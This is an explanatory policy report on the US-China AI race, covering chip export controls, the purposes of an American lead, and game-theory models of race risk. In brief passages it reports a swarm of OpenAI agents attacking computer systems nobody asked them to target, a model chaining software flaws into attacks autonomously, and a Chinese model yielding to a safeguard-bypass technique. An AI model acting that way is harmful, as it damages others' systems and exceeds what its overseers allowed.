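# The AI race with China: the case for an American lead, chip export controls and the Gulf

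## AI, advanced chips and the controls on them

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and of the memory and machinery Chinese firms would need to make such chips themselves. The main restrictions date from October 2022. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The second Trump administration has tightened some rules and loosened others.

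The case for concentrating on chips is partly that China already has plenty of data, engineers and factories. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, counts computing power among the few inputs to AI that are both scarce and open to control. Opponents of the policy object for different reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that some want American chips back on sale so that Chinese firms keep depending on them, and that some think the controls push China to build its own chip industry, though Beijing had made that a national goal by 2014. Other opponents object to the race itself, whoever is winning.

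### What compute is for

The kind of AI model discussed here is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Training sets the weights. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them to produce an answer one word or piece of a word at a time.

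Training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and compute is the capacity to do them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes two. By that rule, training a model with a trillion parameters, all used on every token, on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that is still the usual unit for measuring compute, performs about a quadrillion operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the practical rate, the training would take about 7,000 years on one H100 and about 26 days on a hundred thousand of them.

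The example is invented, but the scale is realistic. At the end of 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a leading AI data centre might already hold 100,000 Nvidia processors and cost billions of dollars. The industry was openly discussing centres with a million. Inference takes far less computation per word than training, but a popular model produces so many words that running it also takes enormous numbers of chips. A country short of compute can therefore train fewer large models and make less use of the ones it has.

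Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The main American companies that build them are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX, which now makes Grok, also train large models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Most of the Chinese companies release many of their models as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights. The three leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models.

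### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the arithmetic. GPUs were first used for video games and perform thousands of simple calculations at once. US rules rate the processor by total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 scores about 15,800.

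Besides doing arithmetic, the processor must fetch the numbers it works on. To produce a single token, it has to read every weight that the model uses, and if the memory delivers them slowly, the processor sits idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is designed to prevent this. Manufacturers stack layers of memory, connect them with thousands of vertical wires, and mount the stacks beside the processor. CSIS puts the gain in speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second to 3.35 terabytes. That overstates HBM's advantage, because the lower figure matches a single module of ordinary memory and the higher one matches all the stacks on an H100 combined. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

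The links between chips matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. At one byte per weight, the trillion-parameter model above takes up a terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 of them, which must exchange intermediate results for every token. In training, thousands of chips must also keep their copies of the weights in sync. A large cluster of fast processors with poor links therefore delivers much less than the processors' combined speed.

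### Who makes what

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design AI chips that other companies manufacture, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Google and Amazon also design AI chips, largely for their own data centres. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which American Action Forum cites, Nvidia's chips provided 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent. Chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, provided a small but growing share. An Nvidia processor in a Shanghai data centre counts towards Nvidia's 67 percent, so these figures don't measure how much computing capacity China has.

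TSMC in turn depends on equipment from other companies. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Most of the other crucial tools, which deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In 2024 the United States accounted for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each.

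The HBM market is even more concentrated. In 2023 two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, held 53 and 38 percent of it, and the American firm Micron held the remaining 9 percent. A few companies in a few friendly countries therefore control several steps required to make advanced AI chips. The export controls rely on this, but their main weakness also comes from it, because Washington needs the cooperation, or at least the compliance, of firms that are not American.

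Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, with its Ascend line, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the leading manufacturer. CSIS judged in December 2024 that SMIC was basically the only Chinese firm potentially able to make such chips. SMIC has no access to EUV machines, but it has produced chips of the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations) on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It did this by multipatterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips the same way before moving to EUV.

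As late as the end of 2024, Huawei relied on the same three foreign suppliers as everyone else for memory, mostly on Samsung. Even so, Chinese chips have gained market share in China. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the market research firm TrendForce projected they would take 50 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

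### How the export controls work

Under American law, an export control is a requirement to ask permission before exporting. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations and handles the licences. Its Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

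BIS reviews license applications under a published policy. For China, the general policy is to approve goods going to civilian buyers for civilian purposes, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Advanced AI chips have mostly faced a stricter "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Case-by-case review falls between the two. The government can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled items. It can also do so overnight, because the 2018 Act exempts these rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and invite comments first.

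Under the chip controls, a company headquartered in China faces the same licence requirement at its foreign subsidiaries as it does at home, so Huawei cannot lawfully avoid the HBM rule by buying through an office in Vietnam. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May that they still need licences for such sales.

Other rules apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names companies and people whom the government has reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A listing generally means that the buyer's suppliers need a licence for anything under BIS's jurisdiction, including low-technology consumer goods that are otherwise uncontrolled. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. It covers only the buyers it names, and in September 2025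 the Congressional Research Service pointed out that ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was still absent and could still buy American chipmaking equipment. A further set of rules depends on how the goods will be used. For instance, an exporter who knows that goods will serve Chinese military intelligence needs a licence whatever the goods are.

Much of the industry is outside the United States, so controls on American exports alone would be easy to evade. Two tests therefore bring some foreign products under US law. The first generally does not cover a product if controlled American components make up less than 25 percent of it. The second, the foreign direct product rule, may require an American licence even for a product with no American parts, if the plant that made it relies on certain American technology, software or machines.

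The first Trump administration used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from manufacturing chips that Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC's factories relied heavily on American equipment. The rule now also covers HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. In December 2024 BIS extended it to chipmaking machines, so a machine containing even one chip made with American equipment may fall under it. CSIS observed that this could conceivably cover every chipmaking machine on Earth, including those that Chinese firms build from Chinese parts, but BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

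American officials do not expect Chinese firms operating in China to apply for American licences. When the rule works, it works on foreign companies with American business to lose, such as Robert Bosch, the German engineering group. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Bosch would pay $36 million for sending Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software without licences between 2020 and 2024. The goods were not AI chips, and Bosch had exported them from outside the United States, which gives some idea of how far the Entity List and the product rule reach together.

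The law covers more exports than BIS can check. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it leaves most of the checking to exporters. It publishes warning signs for them to look for, and its officers visit some foreign buyers before or after a shipment to confirm that the buyer is real and the goods are where they should be.

### Chronology

Until 2022 Washington worked mainly buyer by buyer, through the Entity List. These are the chief steps since then.

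- October 2022: BIS began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightened its performance limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below them, and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries.
- December 2024: BIS added HBM and more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls, widened the foreign direct product rule and put 140 more companies on the Entity List.
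- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips that sorted the whole world into three tiers.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China if the US government received a 25 percent payment.
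- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- June 2026: The Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and so extended control from chips to the AI systems themselves.
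- November 2026: BIS began to require licences for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.
- December 2026: The House of Representatives prepared to vote on the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, cite.

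## Deciding what a lead over China is for

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, replacing an older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. The new goal has no upper limit, so an official who adopts it still has to decide how much trade, money or goodwill to give up for another month of lead, and that depends on what the lead is for.

Supporters of an American lead give at least five reasons for it: military advantage, first access to dangerous cyber tools, limiting repression, writing the rules, and the chance that a lead will reinforce itself. These reasons call for different kinds of lead, and a country can be ahead in one contest while behind in another. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between the two countries, including those to invent better models, get AI into national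 security agencies, get it into the economy and shape the technology that other countries use.

### Anthropic's two scenarios and Feith's testimony

Anthropic, which would profit from an American lead, makes one of the fullest recent cases for it in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May. The paper describes two possible futures. In the better one, Washington has tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and has disrupted distillation, in which Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When an American lab releases a model with a startling new ability in 2028, China has no comparable model until 2029 or 2030.

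In the worse future, Washington has left the gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has deployed them across industry and the armed forces faster than the United States has, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world from their data centres.

Anthropic says the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts now. It doesn't estimate how long a lead each purpose would require. It also argues that a comfortable lead would leave companies and governments more room for safety measures.

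Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and the measures it recommends would handicap Chinese competitors that charge less or give their models away. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the paper's agenda "self-serving". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes other AI companies and investors promoting the same theme in newspaper advertisements and white papers. These financial interests are a good reason to check each premise, but they don't make the premises false. Nvidia has a financial interest on the other side, since it would like to sell more chips to China.

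David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reached similar conclusions before the Senate Banking Committee in June. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he told senators that China is strong in talent, energy and engineering, and that compute is likely to decide the contest. He described the stakes as personalised power, meaning that AI lets an army pick out individual commanders and a government follow individual citizens.

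### Military advantage

The military argument holds only if AI affects who wins battles, China's forces depend on the models and chips that American policy can hold back, and American forces use what American companies invent.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to find American ships and submarines, to make and detect deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also wanted systems to advise commanders, partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting.

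A request for a system does not show that the PLA has one that works. But CSET, the Georgetown University centre where the three researchers work, also gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years, so the PLA is certainly spending some of the money. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or defence research institutes rather than commercial AI firms.

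More recent documents show a clearer link to American chips. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found PLA units asking for those models to translate, analyse images and flight paths, command groups of unmanned vehicles and support "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range with DeepSeek built in. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of such documents from about six months of 2025. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial labs will slow the PLA, because those labs make the country's best models.

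They also found direct requests for American hardware, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on it. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba one with 32 billion. That request proves Huang wrong about the PLA's interest, but it also complicates the case for a frontier lead. Both models were well short of the frontier even then, and the larger one fits on a single H100 at one byte per parameter. Export controls are also unlikely to keep sixteen chips out of a country the size of China.

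Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget chief of the US intelligence agencies, make this objection in The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. They argue that armed forces need tested, certified models suited to the task, whether or not those models are the best in the world. American certification alone can take more than a year. Michael Daugherty, a cybersecurity executive writing for RealClearMarkets, likewise thinks many military uses depend less on frontier hardware than on specialised systems and on joining them together.

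Feith's own examples fit that view fairly well. He pointed to Israel's first-night strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025, and to the drones Ukraine launched from deep inside Russia. He did not claim either operation needed a frontier model.

The military value of a lead in AI models depends on how fast an army can adopt new ones. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new ability in weeks, but gives no example of an army doing so. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says it takes years. If so, a lead of a few months would be gone before the military could field the new models. Even a 24-month lead would help only if the Pentagon moved faster than the PLA, which Probasco and her colleagues don't take for granted. For this argument to hold, the US must lead in working military systems for as long as the rivalry lasts. Chip controls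 can help by making it harder for the PLA to run AI on a large scale, but they can't make the Pentagon adopt AI faster.

### First access to cyber capability

Software is the most likely exception to slow military adoption, because a military can use a newly discovered flaw without building a new aircraft. The argument is that AI models will find flaws much faster than people can, and that whoever has such a model first can repair its own systems, break into other people's, or both. This requires a lead in model capability that lasts long enough to make the repairs.

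In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain several together into an attack without human help. Anthropic reports that, with the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. *China's own Mythos is coming*, a Financial Times article by a former National Security Council official, argues that American cybersecurity now depends on making the lead over China as large as possible.

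The head start was short in at least one respect. On 1 July, UnHerd (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a new model from Zhipu could rival Mythos at tasks such as finding security bugs. Chinese models were still behind at working autonomously, which matters a great deal for turning a list of bugs into a successful attack. But defenders who had planned on a year or more to fix the bugs would have had less than three months before a rival could start looking for the same ones.

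The other case is more serious and will take longer to repair. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The companies had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity offices had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The newer encryption uses different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses.

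This is close to an ideal case for having the lead. American companies found the problem, their government heard about it before its rivals did, and defenders have a warning. But two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that any lab with a good enough model could do the same. The companies point out that American labs are not the only ones.

### A worked example: eight months' head start

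Suppose a government gets sole use of a flaw-finding model on 1 January, and its rival gets an equally good one on 1 September. In the first weeks the model finds 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The government reports all of them, and by the end of May the developers have fixed 8,000. As people then install the updates, the share of machines still exposed halves every two months.

By 1 September about 35 percent of machines still lack the fixes, and nobody has fixed the other 2,000 flaws, so the head start has closed about 52 percent of the openings. A lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, would raise that share to almost 80 percent. Faster updates would also raise it. If the exposed share halved every month instead of every two, the original eight months would close 70 percent of the openings, which would take eleven months at the slower pace. The figures are invented,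 but they show why a government that wants a lead for this purpose should care about hospitals and water companies that install updates late. Faster updates can close as many openings as several extra months of lead, and they don't require anything of China.

The government could instead keep some of the flaws for its spies. Every flaw it keeps also leaves its own country's machines open to attack, because both countries run much of the same software. A flaw loses most of its value to the spies if a developer happens to fix it or the rival's model finds it. But the access they gained through it can outlast the eight months. A spy who got into a network in March may still be there in October, after the flaw has been fixed.

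Several things could end the advantage before September. The rival might catch up early, steal the model or train a similar one on its outputs. Someone might publish an open-weight model with the same ability, which would make it available to criminals too. Repairs can also reveal flaws, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, find what was fixed and exploit it against anyone who has not updated. Staying ahead would help again only when the next model found flaws that this one had missed.

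Defenders have a harder job with cryptography, and eight months gives them very little time. Replacing an encryption method means changing every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI have more warning than anyone, and they expect their own switch to run into the first half of 2027. A later repair also cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded. Probasco and her colleagues found a PLA request to test AI on several encryption methods, including one that Japan's government used until 2013. They took it as a sign that the PLA may want to read old intercepted traffic as well as new.

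### Limiting repression

Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else. Anthropic argues that AI could remove that need, and that China would export the technology. It cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. The PLA requests include similar systems to recognise people by their faces and gait, recover deleted data from phones and score users by the websites they have registered on. The researchers could not tell whether those users were soldiers or the public.

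It is less clear how an American lead would prevent any of this inside China. Probasco and her colleagues already rank China as a leader in facial recognition. A model two years behind the American frontier may be good enough to read people's messages, and reading them takes little compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 30 billion parameters would need 6 × 10²³ operations a day to read 10,000 tokens from each of a billion people, which is the work of about 17,000 H100s. An estimate that Feith cites implies that China had around two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the task would take under 1 percent of them.

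Watching video, following up what the model flags or arguing with millions of people individually would take far more compute, so a chip shortage would still force the police to set priorities. But this purpose calls for an indefinite cap on China's total compute, and depends little on how far the best American model is ahead of the best Chinese one.

The case is stronger for exports. A foreign government that wants a surveillance system has to buy it from someone, and Chinese suppliers will sell fewer if they have no chips to spare. American suppliers would then have to refuse the same customers, or those customers would simply buy from them instead. Feith's question about whether governments with AI will remain subject to elections, courts and civil liberties also applies to the country in the lead.

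### Writing the rules

Anthropic expects the political systems that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for everyone, and it values a 12 to 24 month lead partly because democracies could use that time to write them. Beijing also cares who writes the rules. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review quoted President Xi Jinping as wanting AI "always under human control" while opposing "placing one country's security over that of others", a clear reference to American export controls.

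The case for a lead is weakest where it assumes that having the best model brings influence. Standards tend to follow what people use, and people often use what is cheap. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Singapore's national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market because its customers are unusually willing to switch models, and Anthropic counters that businesses still adopt open-weight models less than closed ones. Even so, China made these gains while American models were ahead.

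If the goal is influence, the United States has to lead in adoption abroad until other countries have built their systems around American products. That goal can even be a reason to oppose chip controls. Daugherty wants to sell more chips to China so that Chinese developers stay on American technology. Feith replies that sales inside China are the wrong measure, because they would help Chinese cloud and model companies compete everywhere else. Neither has shown which effect is larger.

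### A lead that compounds

Many of these difficulties would matter less if a small lead grew into a very large one by itself. AI models increasingly help develop their successors, and more compute lets a lab run more experiments and so find more ways to use compute well. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in methods, and then a durable lead in AI.

A lead in ability can grow while the lead in time stays the same. Suppose two labs improve at the same rate, one eight months behind the other, and AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level of ability. The leader reaches that level first and makes 16 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the follower gets there, so the gap in ability doubles. The follower then speeds up too, and reaches each new level eight months after the leader did. The lead in time grows only if the leader keeps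 getting a bigger boost than the follower, for example because it has more chips to run the experiments its AI proposes.

That makes compounding the strongest of the five arguments for controlling chips in particular, though it also has the least direct evidence. A short lead might be enough if it came at the right moment, but nobody knows when that is. Copying reduces the leader's advantage, since a follower that can distil the leader's models gets part of the benefit without doing the research. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that there is any threshold beyond which one country keeps the gains. They expect competition and free models to spread them, and they point out that the gap narrowed during three years of controls. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to smuggled chips, rented computing and distillation, all of which it thinks Washington could curb.

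### Whether wide use matters more than the best model

The most developed scholarly objection to concentrating on the frontier comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he found that some countries gained more than others from past industrial revolutions because they spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. The usual explanation had been that they dominated the new industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools in one industry after another, with plenty of ordinary mechanical engineers to run them. In the 1980s, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, while the United States made wider use of computers.

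Applied to AI, the theory favours the country where the most factories, clinics and offices use the technology well. This argument has since become common in Washington. Just Security published a version of it. In July, an analyst told the Washington Post that if Chinese models kept improving, the race would be about deploying frontier capability (report carried by The Nightly as *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*).

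Official Chinese policy looks much more like Ding's contest than a race to build the most intelligent machine. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve other industries and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The AI Plus initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave the initiative targets of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Robots are another priority, and the Chinese firm Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Open-weight models also help adoption, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two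 Loops* (2026), because factories and logistics networks can run them cheaply.

There is some evidence that China is pursuing AGI. SCSP (2025), an American technology policy group, identified two national programmes in Beijing that openly aim at AGI, and Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it too. But spending plans are stronger evidence, and they suggest that China is not racing to build it. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public.

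Graylin and Rosenwasser think China's response to the H200 is the clearest sign that it isn't sprinting for AGI. When Washington agreed to sell the chip, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, although it was better than anything they could get at home. They argue that a country sprinting for AGI would have taken it. Feith offers other explanations. Some officials may want to force the labs to use Huawei's chips, others may be holding out for Blackwell chips, and China may already have better chips through smuggling and overseas data centres. The refusal does count against an all-out sprint, but it fits equally well with a government that expects a long race and wants its own chip industry before the race ends.

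Even if Ding is right, chips still matter, because every factory that uses a model needs computing power to run it. His theory doesn't make China the favourite, either. In a 2023 article he argued that China is considerably worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, and that outsiders overrate China as a result. Anthropic, however, concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

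The disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. The industrial revolutions Ding describes took decades, and machine tools could not design better machine tools by themselves. If AI research accelerates as Anthropic expects, a lead at the frontier could decide much of the outcome before adoption, which is slower, has time to matter. If it doesn't, a country that focused on staying 12 months ahead and left its hospitals and army on old software will have pursued the wrong goal.

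## Weighing the dangers of racing

Before restricting anything, an official has to ask whether trying to stay ahead of China makes an accident or a war more likely than a specific alternative would. Trying to stay a year ahead could well be more dangerous than an agreement to slow down that both countries kept, yet safer than a race in which they were level. If Washington stopped competing and Beijing carried on, the danger would depend largely on how careful the Chinese labs were. People who disagree about racing are often comparing it with different alternatives.

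### How a race can cause an accident

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

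A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, and both know these figures. If both took full precautions, the first team would win by 0.5 to 0.1. But the second team has nothing to lose, so it would give up nearly all its precautions if that won the race. The first team can rule out defeat only by raising its own score to 1.1, which means cutting its safety level to 0.4. It then wins, but with a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. The second team creates this risk by being close behind, even though it never builds anything. If the gap in capability were 1 or more, the first team could take full precautions and still win.

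The overall risk is an average across all the capabilities the teams might have. Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 2 | e = 1, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

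The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams. It is also safer when µ is higher, because the gaps between teams are then usually too wide for skimping on safety to change the winner. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether skimping would help it win, and when µ is 2 the risk isn't worth taking. It has more reason to take that risk if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close.

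That result counts against trying to measure the gap with China precisely. But governments also need information about each other to make and check agreements, which the model doesn't include. The three researchers themselves warned that secrecy can hinder trust.

The model leaves out much more. Capabilities are fixed, so no team can decide to pursue a lead, copy the leader, sabotage it or start a war. There is one race with one winner, and safety work never makes a better product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. That fits an AI that escapes human control everywhere better than it fits a failure whose victims are mostly in one country. The percentages are not forecasts, but the model does explain why a careful team might take risks in a race that it would never take alone.

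### Whether a wide lead leaves room for safety

In the model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, and Anthropic thinks real companies and governments would behave in much the same way. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs were level or close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release AI models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

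It also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for bypassing safeguards was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. These are good reasons not to want a Chinese lab in front, but they aren't evidence that American labs would use a longer lead to work on safety.

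A more basic difficulty is that the relevant gap in the model is between the top two teams, whatever their countries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, and they would be just as close together if China fell 24 months behind.

In September 2026, four months after Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his proposal, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers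 used it to make models safer. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call.

Amodei says that American companies could do this without giving up the national lead. That depends on how large the lead is. If it is eight months, and American labs stop for six months of safety work while China keeps its pace, two months remain. So the claim that a lead allows time for safety work has some merit, provided someone is willing to use the lead that way. President Trump has been reluctant. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that in September he said he didn't want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was treating the lead as a reason to keep going, but the safety argument depends on using it to pause.

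Anthropic also expects a large lead to help in negotiations, since Beijing would have more to gain from a deal. The objection is that a country far behind has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it there. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to put them under international control once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused and built its own weapons. One case involving another technology isn't conclusive, but it is a bad precedent for bargaining from a monopoly.

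### Whether seeking a lead provokes the rival

In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply this idea to AI in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the case for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, usually assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If Chinese leaders believe that too, they have a strong reason to keep the United States from winning, whether by racing, sabotage or war. They also argue that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and that success would give a few people in the winning country dangerous power.

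They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. A small invented example shows how much turns on this. Suppose that building superintelligence first, and safely, is worth 10 points to a country, and that there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both countries equally if either of them tries. If both try, each is equally likely to get there first. One country's average result is then:

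| | Catastrophe costs 50 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | +4 | −11 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −15.5 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −5 | −20 |

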